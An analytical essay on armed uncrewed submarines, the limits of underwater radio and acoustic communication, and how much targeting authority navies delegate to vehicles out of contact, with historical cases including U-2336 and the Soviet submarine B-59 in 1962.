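# Uncrewed submarines, the limits of undersea communication, and autonomous authority in war

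## What uncrewed submarines are and what it means to delegate a mission

An uncrewed submarine is a large, reusable underwater vehicle that carries no crew. Navies call the biggest class XLUUVs, short for extra-large uncrewed underwater vehicles. Most are still prototypes, but some already carry weapons. In September 2026, Britain's Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo (Barrett, 2026, *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible*).

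Uncrewed submarines can stay underwater for weeks. Seawater blocks most radio signals, and sound carries very little data through it, so for long stretches nobody can give the vehicles orders. The people who send one out therefore have to settle beforehand which decisions it may make by itself. Delegating a mission means granting the machine this authority before it leaves, knowing that it may use it days later in circumstances they can only guess at.

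### Three kinds of system

There is no standard classification of uncrewed vessels. *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), first divides them into surface craft and underwater craft. This division also roughly separates vehicles that can use radio from those that mostly cannot.

Uncrewed submarines are the largest underwater drones, a term that covers any uncrewed underwater vehicle, steered or autonomous. The smallest drones weigh under 50 kilograms, and crews can launch them by hand over a ship's side. The large classes start at around 10 tonnes and launch from a pier or a specialised ship, according to Furgolle (2026) in *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations. Furgolle lists eleven countries with a recent extra-large uncrewed underwater vehicle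 (XLUUV) project, and one Chinese vehicle is more than 40 metres long. A torpedo also moves and steers without a crew, but a navy expects to recover a drone and not a torpedo. One-way attack drones have begun to blur that distinction. For now, militaries mainly use underwater drones for surveillance and mine clearance.

Armed devices on the seabed stay where a navy puts them. They include mines, torpedoes in capsules and, more recently, weapons in submerged containers, such as the Interceptigon from the Greek company Delian. Because these devices don't move, the only decision delegated to them is whether to fire. Mobile vehicles may come to resemble them, because some can loiter in a low-energy mode for days, weeks or months, as García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom (2025) note in *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare*, another UNIDIR publication.

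Long-range naval drones are uncrewed boats that travel on the surface or partly submerged, so they can keep a radio or satellite link. The largest American designs are about the size of a large patrol craft. The US Navy plans to fit them with weapons or sensors and operate them alongside crewed ships, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). Many naval drones exceed 40 knots, while the faster underwater vehicles reach about 15.

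García García and colleagues verified 43 attacks by uncrewed vessels between 2019 and 2024. Surface drones carried out almost all of them, and all but two took place in the Black Sea or the Red Sea. Yet most of the 60 development programmes they found, spread over 17 countries, are for underwater vehicles. Surface drones are a useful comparison for uncrewed submarines because they work in the same sea against the same kinds of target, but usually in contact with a human operator.

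### Two meanings of "autonomy"

Engineers and naval officers use "autonomy" to mean both endurance, which is how long a vehicle can run without refueling or recharging, and decision-making autonomy, which is what the vehicle may decide without a person. Furgolle calls these "endurance" and "mission autonomy", but elsewhere in the same study says that drones cruise slowly, at 5 to 10 knots, to increase their "autonomy", which there clearly means endurance.

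How long a vehicle can operate doesn't determine how much it decides for itself. An underwater glider, which moves by changing its buoyancy and uses very little power, can stay at sea for months while following a plan that a scientist wrote on shore. A modern heavyweight torpedo runs for far less time but makes tactical decisions all the way to its target. So when a brochure promises 45 days of autonomy, the figure describes the fuel supply and doesn't indicate who picks the targets.

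Longer endurance increases the need for decision-making autonomy but does not provide the means for it. A vehicle that stays out for weeks will meet events its planners did not foresee, and it is more useful if it can respond to them. But its sensors and onboard computers draw on the same limited energy store as its propeller. In *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026), Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, says that merely crossing the Atlantic or Pacific uses up a great deal of a vehicle's space, energy and computing power.

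### A ladder of delegation

Attempts to grade machine authority began with undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles for the US Navy and proposed a ten-step scale, ranging from the human doing everything to the computer acting and ignoring the human. The shorter scale below focuses more specifically on the decision that people hand over.

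| Rung | What people settle | What the machine settles |
|---|---|---|
| Remote steering | Every turn, as it happens | Almost nothing |
| Following a programmed route | Track, depth and timing, before departure | Small fixed reactions, such as stopping at an obstacle |
| Replanning the route | Destination, limits, forbidden areas | The track |
| Attacking a target a human chose | Which ship | How to approach and hit it |
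| Choosing a target within a set class and area | What kind of ship, where, between which dates | Which ship, and when to attack |
| Choosing the mission's aims | At most a general purpose | What to attempt at all |

Any such ladder is a simplification. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in an essay for War on the Rocks that people use "autonomy" for three independent things: the command relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision it automates. The ladder ranks machines by the type of decision, so a simple machine can be on a high rung. A naval mine plans no route and has hardly any computing power, yet it determines which ship it destroys. A vehicle can also have the authority of a high rung without that of the lower ones. For example, a navy could give a drone a rigid route but wide freedom to shoot along it.

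### One patrol at each rung

Suppose a navy at war sends an uncrewed submarine to watch a strait 600 nautical miles from port. At 5 knots the passage takes five days each way, so a 20-day patrol leaves ten days in the strait. If the vehicle circles there at 2 knots, it covers about 3,100 kilometres in all. On paper, that is well within the capability of the Guardian, a fuel-cell vehicle from the Canadian company Cellula Robotics. Strachan (2026), in *From CONOPS to Kill Chains*, credits it with a range of 5,000 kilometres and 45 days submerged.

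On day 7 of the patrol, a fishing fleet spreads its nets across the planned track. On day 12, an enemy landing ship enters the strait. On day 14, the two governments agree to a ceasefire.

**Remote steering.** A pilot ashore would make every turn. The patrol could not take place as planned, because a vehicle cannot practically trail a cable for 600 nautical miles and sound does not carry steering commands that far at a useful rate. The vehicle would have to travel with an antenna above the water for 20 days, giving up the concealment it was bought for. A naval drone could do the job this way, and its pilot could call off an attack within seconds of the ceasefire.

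On a **programmed route**, the vehicle follows a track that officers load before departure. When its sonar detects the nets, it stops, or climbs or moves sideways by a fixed distance. If none of those responses fits, the patrol fails. The vehicle records the sound of the landing ship but doesn't respond to it, and the ceasefire doesn't change its behavior.

The idea of lost-link behaviour, meaning what a vehicle is programmed to do when communication fails, comes from aerial drones. For an aircraft, losing the link is a fault, and flying home is a common response. An uncrewed submarine loses the link when it dives, so at this rung its lost-link behaviour is more or less the whole mission plan. Today's vehicles are around this rung, perhaps half a rung higher. Furgolle describes them as able to adjust a route and avoid obstacles, but "largely pre-programmed".

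**Replanning the route.** Now the officers supply a destination, an energy reserve and a list of forbidden areas, and the vehicle works out the track. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) draws the line between automated and autonomous systems at about this point. Automated systems follow rigid rules, while autonomous ones form several courses of action and select one. On day 7 the vehicle goes 40 miles around the nets, and nobody at headquarters knows where it is. Even with no weapon involved, a detour through waters that another state's submarines patrol may cause an incident that no officer chose to risk.

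**Attacking a target a human chose.** On day 12, staff ashore learn from other sources that the landing ship has sailed, and they order the vehicle to sink it. The vehicle provides terminal guidance, which is onboard steering during the last part of the attack. On land or in the air, this kind of delegated authority has fairly clear limits, since the target is often in view when the human picks it.

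An order naming a particular ship can be out of date by the time a submerged vehicle receives it. If the vehicle comes shallow to listen for messages once a day, a ship making 15 knots can move 360 nautical miles between the staff's decision and the vehicle receiving it. The vehicle then has to find the ship again and judge, mostly from sound, that it is the one the staff meant. The more searching and matching the vehicle does, the less the human's choice determines which ship it selects, and at some point the order in effect covers any ship similar to the one the staff chose. Delegation in which a human chooses the specific ship therefore seems to be the least stable level at sea.

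Strachan imagines an anti-submarine scenario in which a large uncrewed vehicle detects a contact and releases a small drone, which carries a report to the surface. A patrol aircraft then combines that report with data from seabed sensors and prepares the attack. This keeps the firing decision with the aircraft, but it requires an aircraft nearby and some minutes to spare.

**Choosing a target within a set class and area.** Before departure, the officers authorise an attack on any landing ship of a given type inside the strait from day 6 to day 15. This is pre-delegation, permission given in advance to make a decision later under stated conditions. Rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom a force may use weapons, have to be expressed as sound signatures, a boundary on a chart and time limits. Another of Strachan's scenarios involves this level of delegation. A small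 detachment of marines on a remote island rotates strike drones through a waterway, where the drones engage enemy surface traffic autonomously.

On day 12 the vehicle matches the landing ship's signature and fires. If the ship had arrived on day 15, one day into the ceasefire, the vehicle would still have fired. The officers could have set the permission to lapse after a few days without renewal, but the vehicle would then have had to keep coming up to renew it or spend the rest of the patrol in the strait unable to use its weapons. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015) singled out the combination of long missions, changing circumstances and little contact as particularly problematic. It also noted that a ship's sound signature changes with wear and refits, so the signatures stored on board go out of date, as the orders do.

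*Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes a human "in the loop", for whom the machine stops and waits, from a human "on the loop", who watches the machine act and can step in. The second arrangement is a middle ground in other kinds of warfare, but it needs a live link, so it is mostly unavailable to uncrewed submarines. A navy that sends a vehicle deep for days must either have it wait for permission or let it act with nobody watching.

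**Choosing the mission's aims.** The officers tell the vehicle to hinder the enemy's landing and leave the rest to it. It might abandon the strait on day 9 to follow a supply convoy, or decide that reporting the convoy is worth more than sinking it. Human captains have some of this freedom, though their superiors set their broader objectives. Furgolle puts a machine that can handle complex missions as well as a crew can at the far end of the scale and calls it a distant prospect. Even so, a UK government *Competition document* for the Royal Navy's underwater programme stated a future need for a fully autonomous system as large and capable as current crewed ones.

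Mission-level autonomy, the authority to choose the steps of a whole mission without further human approval, does not require this last rung. A vehicle already has that authority if it replans its own route and picks its own targets within a given class and area for the full 20 days.

### Second strike, flash escalation and the question

A mistake on such a patrol could affect nuclear deterrence far beyond the strait. Several states rely largely on ballistic-missile submarines (SSBNs, if nuclear-powered) for second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. These submarines carry long-range nuclear missiles and survive by staying hidden. If an uncrewed vehicle located a rival's submarine, even by accident, the rival could fear for its deterrent. Furgolle thinks armed drones able to detect and engage such quiet submarines in the open ocean are a long-term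 possibility.

Flash escalation happens when automated systems, reacting to one another, escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. The usual analogy is the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent before they largely recovered, all in well under an hour. Vehicles that cruise at 5 knots seem too slow to cause this kind of escalation, at least before anyone fires a torpedo. UNIDIR's 2015 paper described a slower danger, in which a weapon that is out of contact attacks or collides with a foreign military vessel in a period of tension and provokes retaliation. Because the weapon is out of contact, its owner might first hear of the attack from the victim.

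The same UNIDIR paper reported that experts expected fully autonomous weapons to appear at sea before they appeared on land or in the air, because the sea is relatively "uncluttered". That reason is weak on its own. UNIDIR itself objected that the waters most worth fighting over, such as the Red Sea and the areas around disputed islands in the South and East China Seas, are crowded or contested. Ethicists had done little to test the expectation. Sparrow and Lucas (2016) complained in *When robots rule the waves* that the debate about uncrewed weapons had focused almost entirely on aircraft.

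The limits of undersea communication give the idea of delegating a mission more force. Contact may be impossible, or it may be possible but unwise, because a transmission can reveal the vehicle or give an enemy something to jam. Better underwater modems would help make contact possible but would do much less to reduce the risks of transmitting.

Still, a navy that cannot communicate with its vehicle can give it a less demanding mission. García García and colleagues found that designers generally program untethered underwater systems with more autonomy than surface ones, but they cite navigation and communication as the reasons, and a vehicle that navigates on its own need not choose its own targets. Communication links also fail above the water. When the US Navy first sent an uncrewed surface vessel to sea with a carrier strike group, in October 2026, Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed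 systems when the mothership goes down?* asked what would happen to such drones if the ship controlling them sank.

Whether autonomous weapons arrived first at sea also depends on which weapons count. If any weapon that selects its own victim counts, they did, long ago, in the form of the naval mine. The comparison is harder for vehicles that move, that navies expect to recover, and that may pick targets for days while nobody can call them off.

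## How seawater limits communication and what that leaves to the machine

Radio fails under water because seawater conducts electricity. A radio wave that enters the sea pushes dissolved salt ions back and forth, and their motion turns the wave's energy into heat. Engineers measure the loss by skin depth, the distance over which a wave's strength falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value. About 14 per cent is left after two skin depths and 5 per cent after three.

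The skin depth in metres is about 503 / √(conductivity × frequency), with conductivity in siemens per metre and frequency in hertz. Seawater has a conductivity of around 4 siemens per metre, so an FM radio signal at 100 megahertz has a skin depth of 2.5 centimetres. At 20 kilohertz, in the very low frequency (VLF) band, the skin depth is 1.8 metres, and at 76 hertz it is 29 metres. Because of the square root, a navy has to cut the frequency to a quarter to double the depth its signal reaches.

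At a depth of 100 metres, seawater has weakened a 76-hertz radio signal by about 30 decibels, a factor of a thousand in power, which a sensitive receiver can compensate for. A 20-kilohertz signal loses almost 490 decibels over the same distance, leaving too little for any receiver to detect. The U.S. Navy's *Extremely Low Frequency Transmitter Site Clam Lake, Wisconsin* (2001), a public fact sheet, gives similar depth limits of tens of feet for VLF and hundreds of feet for 76 hertz.

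### Huge transmitters and one-way messages

Low frequencies have long wavelengths, and an antenna radiates well only if its length is a substantial fraction of the wavelength. The wavelength is 15 kilometres at 20 kilohertz and nearly 4,000 kilometres at 76 hertz. At Clam Lake the Navy strung more than 28 miles of overhead line through a forest and synchronized the site with a second one in Michigan, 148 miles away. It chose the area because the bedrock conducts poorly, which drives the current deep into the ground and in effect enlarges the antenna. Even so, the two sites together radiated only about eight watts. An earlier plan, Project Sanguine, had called for more than 100 buried transmitter bunkers and an antenna grid covering over 3,000 square miles.

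The smaller system worked, and the Navy ran it until 2004, but it was extremely slow. Lincoln Laboratory's *Extremely Low-Frequency Communications*, a history of the research behind the system, describes a test in which the submarine USS Tinosa, submerged in the North Atlantic, received a 20-character message at 0.03 bits per second. Even at five bits a character, the message would have taken almost an hour.

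VLF is faster but still slow. Gast (2019) explains that a VLF antenna is so short for its wavelength that it needs very high power and a highly efficient design. That efficiency confines it to a narrow band, usually 50 to 500 hertz wide, which typically allows 200 bits per second. The antenna on land therefore limits the data rate before the signal reaches the sea.

No submarine can carry a transmitter of this kind, so messages go only to the submarine. Furgolle goes further and says the antennas these bands require don't suit small vehicles at all. That is certainly right for transmitting, but receiving is less demanding. Radio amateurs on land have picked up signals in the 76-hertz region with simple coils and a home computer. Crewed submarines receive by trailing a long wire, and a large uncrewed submarine could presumably do the same.

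At the ceasefire on day 14 of the patrol in the strait, a navy with a VLF station could broadcast an order to stop. A vehicle within 10 or 15 metres of the surface could receive the order without transmitting but could not acknowledge it, so the staff ashore would not know whether the vehicle had stopped.

### Sound carries further, but slowly

Sound is the only practical way to send a message from deep water over a significant distance. It travels at about 1,500 metres per second, so a signal takes about 33 seconds to cross 50 kilometres, and a question and its answer take more than a minute.

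Seawater absorbs high-pitched sound much faster than low-pitched sound. By a standard approximation, the loss per kilometre is about 0.07 decibels at 1 kilohertz, 1.2 decibels at 10 kilohertz and 34 decibels at 100 kilohertz. Over 50 kilometres, the losses are about 3.5, 60 and 1,700 decibels respectively. Long-range modems therefore have to use low frequencies, where there is little bandwidth, so they send data slowly. A single 100-kilometre link has about 1 kilohertz of bandwidth, while ten relay hops of 10 kilometres each would have about 10 kilohertz, according to *Underwater acoustic communications* (Li, Chitre and Stojanovic, 2025). Links shorter than 100 metres may have more than 100 kilohertz, according to *Toward AI-enabled autonomous underwater acoustic networking* (Alshawabka, Enhos and colleagues, 2026).

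A sound signal also reaches the receiver several times, once directly and again as echoes off the surface and the seabed, a problem called multipath. The copies can be spread over tens of milliseconds. At 1,000 bits per second, a spread of 30 milliseconds makes each bit overlap the next 30. The receiver has to separate the copies while waves and the vehicle's movement change the pattern of echoes, often within a tenth of a second. The simplest remedy is to pause after each symbol until the echoes fade, which is reliable but slow.

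Li and colleagues write that tides, bubble clouds and noise from passing ships can interrupt a link for tens of minutes or even hours, and ocean engineers tend to design systems that rely on underwater communication as little as possible.

Recent measurements show how much data rates fall with range. The mapping study *Above and Below* (2026) reports that commercial modems reach up to 62.5 kilobits per second, but only over short distances. In sea trials for *The Design and Data Analysis of an Underwater Seismic Wave System*, a modem sent 6 kilobits per second reliably within 10 kilometres. The equipment in *An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2026) sends 1 kilobit per second over a stable range of 5.5 kilometres. *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026) reports working modems that send 100 bits per second using 30 watts. For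 ranges of tens or hundreds of kilometres, the survey *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives tens to hundreds of bits per second. One kilobit per second is therefore a reasonable estimate over a few kilometres but optimistic over 50.

Suppose an uncrewed submarine photographs a ship and sends the picture as a 1-megabyte file, which is 8 million bits. At 1 kilobit per second, sending it takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes, during which a ship moving at 15 knots travels 33 nautical miles. At 6 kilobits per second it takes 22 minutes, and at 100 bits per second more than 22 hours.

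These times assume that nothing goes wrong and that the receiver doesn't have to confirm anything. The 1-kilobit modem sends packets of at most 200 bytes, so the picture needs 5,000 of them. If the vehicle waited for an acknowledgement after every packet, the signals would spend almost 7 seconds per packet travelling 5 kilometres and back, and the transfer would take about 12 hours. Engineers can acknowledge packets in batches, but then errors take longer to detect.

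### Ways around the water

A vehicle can send much more data if it raises an antenna above the surface or moves very close to another device. The two methods differ in data rate and risk of detection.

| Link | Data rate | Time to send a 1-megabyte image | What may give the vehicle away |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLF broadcast | About 200 bits per second, incoming only | Cannot send | Running shallow or trailing a wire |
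| Acoustic modem | 100 bits to 6 kilobits per second over several kilometres | 22 minutes to 22 hours | Sound that anyone's hydrophones can pick up |
| Mast or surfacing | 4.8 kilobits per second on older naval links, megabits by modern satellite | 28 minutes, or a few seconds | Radar, cameras and radio direction-finding |
| Buoy | As for a mast if tethered, as for a modem if free-floating | Seconds to hours | A float on the surface, and its radio signal |
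| Relay vehicle | No faster than the acoustic hop | 22 minutes to 22 hours | Sound, and a surface craft lingering nearby |
| Optical link | Megabits per second within about 100 metres | Seconds | Very little, but the other device must be close |

A submarine gets its best link by surfacing or raising a mast. Around 2006 a US Navy captain told AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists, that submarines at periscope depth still relied on text-only links of 4.8 kilobits per second. Satellite links have since become much faster. *Self-Supervised Compression and Artifact Correction for Streaming Underwater Imaging Sonar* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured average of 16.1 megabits per second from a satellite terminal at its field sites. A small antenna on a mast washed by waves would be slower, but even a tenth of that rate would send the picture in five seconds.

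A buoy lets a vehicle communicate while staying deep. Around 2010, Lockheed Martin was developing buoys that would link a submarine to a satellite through miles of cable, and free-floating buoys that would turn sound into radio signals. Furgolle objects that masts, buoys and towed antennas are poorly suited to small vehicles because they take up space and energy needed for other things.

The danger of a short exposure has long been disputed. In 1979 the US Navy argued that towed buoys and floating antennas could help an enemy find its missile submarines. GAO, Congress's auditor, replied that the Defense Department's own data did not support the claim that existing methods of receiving messages endangered the force. The Navy had a reason to stress the danger, since it wanted money for the low-frequency system later built at Clam Lake. A vehicle in a narrow strait with enemy radar on both shores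 is in more danger than those submarines, which had whole oceans to hide in.

Relays move the exposed antenna from the submarine to a surface craft or buoy. *An Acoustic Underwater Glider for the Real-Time Transmission of Observation Data* (Zou and Sun, 2025) describes a trial in the South China Sea in which a control centre ashore sent requests by satellite to a wave-powered surface craft. The craft passed them on by sound to a glider up to 5 kilometres away and sent the glider's status back to shore. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026) reports a trial off La Spezia in November 2025 in which an operator on an Italian Navy research vessel used Wi-Fi to reach a modem on a surface buoy and, through it, two submerged vehicles. These relays let operators reach a submerged machine, but they have to stay within a few kilometres of it, so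 an enemy who sees the relay will know roughly where to search.

Light can carry data quickly underwater, but only over a very short range. Laser Focus World's *Free-space Optical Communications* reports megabits per second over less than 150 metres, depending on how clear the water is, and Li and colleagues put the limit at about 100 metres. The two ends of the link also have to point at each other. Such links suit a vehicle that visits a docking station or collects data from a seabed sensor in friendly waters. They would be little use in the strait unless the navy had already hidden a station there.

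### Small orders and large evidence

An order to fire needs very few bits. If the vehicle keeps a numbered list of 64 contacts and recognises eight commands, "Attack contact 14" takes nine bits. A code proving that the message is genuine might add 128, bringing the total to 137. A VLF station can send that in under a second, and a slow acoustic modem in about a second and a half. The 1-megabyte picture is almost 60,000 times as large.

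An officer deciding whether to give that order needs far more than 137 bits. The officer has to know whether the contact is really a landing ship, whether fishing boats are beside it, and whether it is damaged or trying to surrender. Imaging sonar, which builds pictures from echoes, needs at least 10.7 megabits per second after ordinary video compression, Qian and colleagues report. That is more than 10,000 times what a 1-kilobit-per-second modem carries. A link to a hidden vehicle can therefore carry permission to attack at a far lower data rate than it would need to carry the evidence for or against attacking.

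The asymmetry is less severe than it looks because an order to stop is as short as an order to fire, and because the evidence doesn't always have to come from the vehicle. If satellites or aircraft are following a landing ship, staff ashore can assess the ship from those images and send only the order. They can't do this when only the vehicle can observe the target, as would usually be the case if the target were submerged.

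Better compression might also shrink the evidence. Software that Qian and colleagues built to count salmon in three rivers reduces sonar video to 0.0118 bits per pixel. At that compression, one frame of 1,280 by 800 pixels comes to about 12,000 bits, which a modem sending 1 kilobit per second could transmit in 12 seconds. But the software sends the unchanging background once a week and, for each frame, only what moves, and the background keeps changing for a vehicle travelling along a strait.

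Another approach is to send only the data that the vehicle's software selects as important. The robots in *Above and Below* pick out the sonar returns that stand out from the noise and pack them into rectangles, which reduces their average traffic to between about 1 and 3.4 kilobits per second in three test environments. Furgolle describes a more drastic version, already in use, in which the vehicle classifies and locates a target on board, then sends the result by sound as a short text message. An officer who reads "landing ship, 92 per cent" and replies "attack" has given an order, but has had no chance to check the classification. I would count that as only a weak form of human approval, though a navy could describe it as full human control.

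Generative models, AI that produces pictures from descriptions, make the problem worse in one respect, because the details they add may differ from the original image. In *Cross-Modal Semantic Successive Refinement for Generative Image Communication over Underwater Acoustic Channels*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) send a caption and compact visual data, from which a model at the other end rebuilds the image. At their largest settings, the compressed visual detail comes to about 7,000 bits before error correction. They tested the method in simulation, using everyday photographs of 128 by 128 pixels and recordings of a 750-metre acoustic link in a fjord. They warn that the model may generate inaccurate details when too little visual information arrives. *AquaScope* (2025), a system for divers' phones, also uses a generative decoder to fill in parts of a picture that the water has corrupted.

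That is acceptable for photographs of fish but could be disastrous in a decision to attack. Pei and colleagues train their model to make the picture agree with the caption, and in practical use another AI model aboard the vehicle would write the caption. If that model mistook a hospital ship for a landing ship, the officer ashore might receive a sharp, convincing picture of a landing ship. The picture would look like independent evidence but would partly repeat the vehicle's mistake.

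### Four responses to silence

Suppose the vehicle has received nothing from shore for two days when the landing ship enters the strait on day 12 of the patrol. It can surface to request instructions, wait for a message, attack under prior permission, or let the ship pass. The officers must choose among these before the vehicle leaves, as part of setting its lost-link behaviour.

If the vehicle surfaces to ask for a decision, a good satellite link sends its picture of the ship in seconds, and most of the delay comes from the people ashore. If they take 20 minutes to answer, a ship travelling at 15 knots will have moved 5 nautical miles, and a vehicle that cruises at 5 knots may no longer be in a position to attack. The vehicle will also have exposed itself in a place the enemy is watching, perhaps twice, once to send the question and once to collect the answer.

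The vehicle can stay hidden while it waits for a broadcast or its next planned contact. This works well if the landing ship anchors and spends a day unloading. If the ship is only passing through, it gets 10 nautical miles farther away every hour.

Prior permission, or pre-delegation, keeps the vehicle hidden and avoids delay. But the officers' knowledge is now 12 days old, and nobody examines the evidence from the strait before the vehicle fires the torpedo.

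Abstaining means that the vehicle records the ship, holds its fire and reports when it can next communicate. Unlike waiting, abstaining is a decision not to attack. The navy loses the shot, but the report may let an aircraft or a crewed submarine attack later.

A navy can combine these approaches, for example by programming the vehicle to request instructions about large warships, to avoid attacking anything near fishing boats, and otherwise to wait. With any combination, the vehicle cannot determine why it is receiving no messages. The staff may have no news, a receiver may have failed, an enemy may be jamming the signal, or the headquarters may no longer exist. So the officers also have to decide whether a permission stays in force or ends when no messages arrive.

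Ending the permission is the safer rule, and low-frequency radio makes it easier to apply than it first appears. A daily message renewing the permission could be as short as the 137-bit order. The vehicle would have to come shallow or trail a wire to receive it, but would not have to transmit. If the ceasefire came on day 14, the staff would stop renewing, and the permission would lapse within a day even if the vehicle received no further messages. This depends on having a VLF station, which is large, fixed and easy for an enemy to find. If the enemy destroyed it, the navy's armed vehicles would all fall back to abstaining, just when the navy might most want them to fight.

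### Does physics force lethal autonomy?

The idea that poor communication is a reason to make machines more independent dates back to at least 2005, when the National Academies' *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* recommended greater autonomy under water partly because it reduces the need to communicate. The report also called for research into better communication. In O'Connor's article, Bruce Jones describes "basic problems of physics" that limit how far, how fast and how much people can communicate with an underwater drone.

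The claim that limited communication forces underwater weapons to choose their own targets depends on three premises: that the vehicle cannot get an answer in time without exposing itself, that somebody must attack the target now, and that this vehicle must do it. Only the first is about physics, and whether it holds depends on the place, the target and the equipment. The other two are judgements about what a war requires, and a navy that rejects either can instruct its vehicle to wait or hold fire.

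Two US Navy officers, Landreth and Pfau, draw a different conclusion from the same physics. They accept that underwater drones can't be controlled continuously, as aerial drones are. In their plan for a future American attack submarine, operators would control the drones when they are fairly close to the crewed vessel and receive occasional status updates when they are farther away. Landreth and Pfau mention the risk that an enemy might intercept the acoustic signals but set it aside, although near an enemy coast operators may well not dare to use the link because of it.

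Better technology would change the drawbacks of each choice. Furgolle expects research into acoustic, optical, magnetic and quantum methods to speed progress, and thinks communication will remain essential for military drones because commanders need to collect their data and give them new instructions. But no modem can make sound travel faster through seawater. AI may help receivers handle echoes and noise, though Alshawabka and colleagues found, using real underwater data, that trained models transferred poorly from one environment to another, and a navy can hardly collect training data in advance from every strait where it may have to fight.

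The argument for lethal autonomy is strongest as a claim about incentives. Transmitting a request for permission to fire exposes the vehicle, waiting often loses the target, and not firing leaves an expensive weapon serving only as a sensor. A navy that has bought armed vehicles to sink ships in closely watched waters will want to authorize attacks in advance, and more so once the fighting has started.

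One of those drawbacks is smaller without a crew, though. If a crewed submarine raises a mast at the wrong moment, dozens of people may die, whereas an uncrewed one puts at risk an expensive machine and whatever secrets an enemy might recover from the wreck. On that count, a navy can have its uncrewed submarines surface for instructions more often than its crewed ones.

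## What crewed submarine commanders may decide when out of contact

For more than a century, navies have sent submarines beyond the reach of headquarters and relied on the people aboard to deal with whatever their orders didn't cover. Supporters of armed uncrewed submarines can argue from this record that governments have long let captains sink ships without asking first, and that an uncrewed submarine would do a similar job under similar orders. The strength of that argument depends on what captains were actually free to decide and how they used that freedom.

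### Commanding a boat that may not answer

Headquarters gives each submarine a patrol area to hunt in. These areas also keep friendly submarines apart, so a captain who hears another submarine nearby can usually assume it isn't friendly. Standing orders cover foreseeable problems such as a broken radio, and rules of engagement cover the use of weapons. Headquarters broadcasts new instructions at set hours and repeats them because it can't count on an acknowledgement.

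Fixed broadcast times can be a burden. In October 1962 Moscow broadcast to its submarines near Cuba every day at midnight Moscow time. This was four in the afternoon local time, so the boats had to raise an antenna in daylight while American aircraft searched for them. Drent (2003) reports in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* that at least one boat asked for a broadcast after dark and did not get it. Reporting back was even harder, and the submarine B-36 needed 48 attempts to get one message through.

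A captain who hears nothing normally carries on under the last orders received, so permission to attack holds until headquarters withdraws it. Some of these permissions have been very broad. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. For more than three and a half years, American captains could choose which Japanese merchant ships to attack and sink them without warning or further permission.

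A standing permission to attack can also outlast the war. On 4 May 1945 Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered German submarines to stop attacking. Three days later U-2336 sank two merchant ships off the east coast of Scotland, and its captain said afterwards that he had not received the order. An uncrewed submarine that fired after the ceasefire in the strait would be making the same mistake, which a human commander could do little to prevent without news of the ceasefire.

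### B-59 and the nuclear torpedo

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet Foxtrot-class diesel submarines left the Kola Peninsula for a planned base in Cuba. Each carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead of about 15 kilotons, roughly the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The American commanders hunting them did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. By the evening of 27 October, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American aircraft and destroyers had kept one of the submarines, B-59, submerged for about 18 hours.

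Accounts conflict on when a captain could use the nuclear torpedo. Drent cites a Russian journalist, Aleksandr Mozgovoi, who interviewed 17 veteran submarine officers and wrote that using it required a special order from the defence minister. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four boats, remembered much looser rules. Stricker, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, quotes him as saying that a vice-admiral told the captains to use the weapon in three cases: if their hull was holed under water, if gunfire holed it on the surface, or if Moscow ordered it. In Ketov's account, the vice-admiral then advised them to fire first and work out what to do afterwards.

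Whichever rule applied, the captain could not fire the torpedo alone. A specially assigned officer slept beside it, carried the keys and had to prepare it for use.

The Americans were dropping small explosive charges as a signal to surface, and had told Moscow what the signal meant. Soviet commanders later said they never received this explanation, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. According to Drent's sources, however, B-59 had picked it up from Moscow's broadcast.

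Two accounts of the next few hours survive. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, says in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* that the crisis happened while the submarine was submerged. The batteries were almost flat, the compartments were at 45 to 50°C, and men on duty were fainting from the bad air. After an unusually violent explosion, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who had been unable to contact the General Staff, lost his temper. He sent for the torpedo officer and ordered him to ready the nuclear weapon, shouting that the war might already have started. He then consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

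In Ketov's version, from a 2012 interview, the boat had already surfaced. Savitsky climbed to the conning tower and saw searchlights, low-flying aircraft and what looked like gunfire. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. Nobody passed the order to the torpedo officer, according to the account published by the National Security Archive (2022).

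Neither witness is ideal, because Orlov did not see what happened on the tower and Ketov was on a different submarine. Arkhipov was there, but he avoided the question in his only known public statement on the subject. In *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arkhipov (1997) describes more than 300 cannon shells fired past the boat and says that a captain could have dived by instinct, and everyone below would then have believed that war had begun. He presents the dive only as a possibility and never mentions the nuclear torpedo or his own part. Drent also doubts the strafing, because the American Tracker aircraft had no machine guns.

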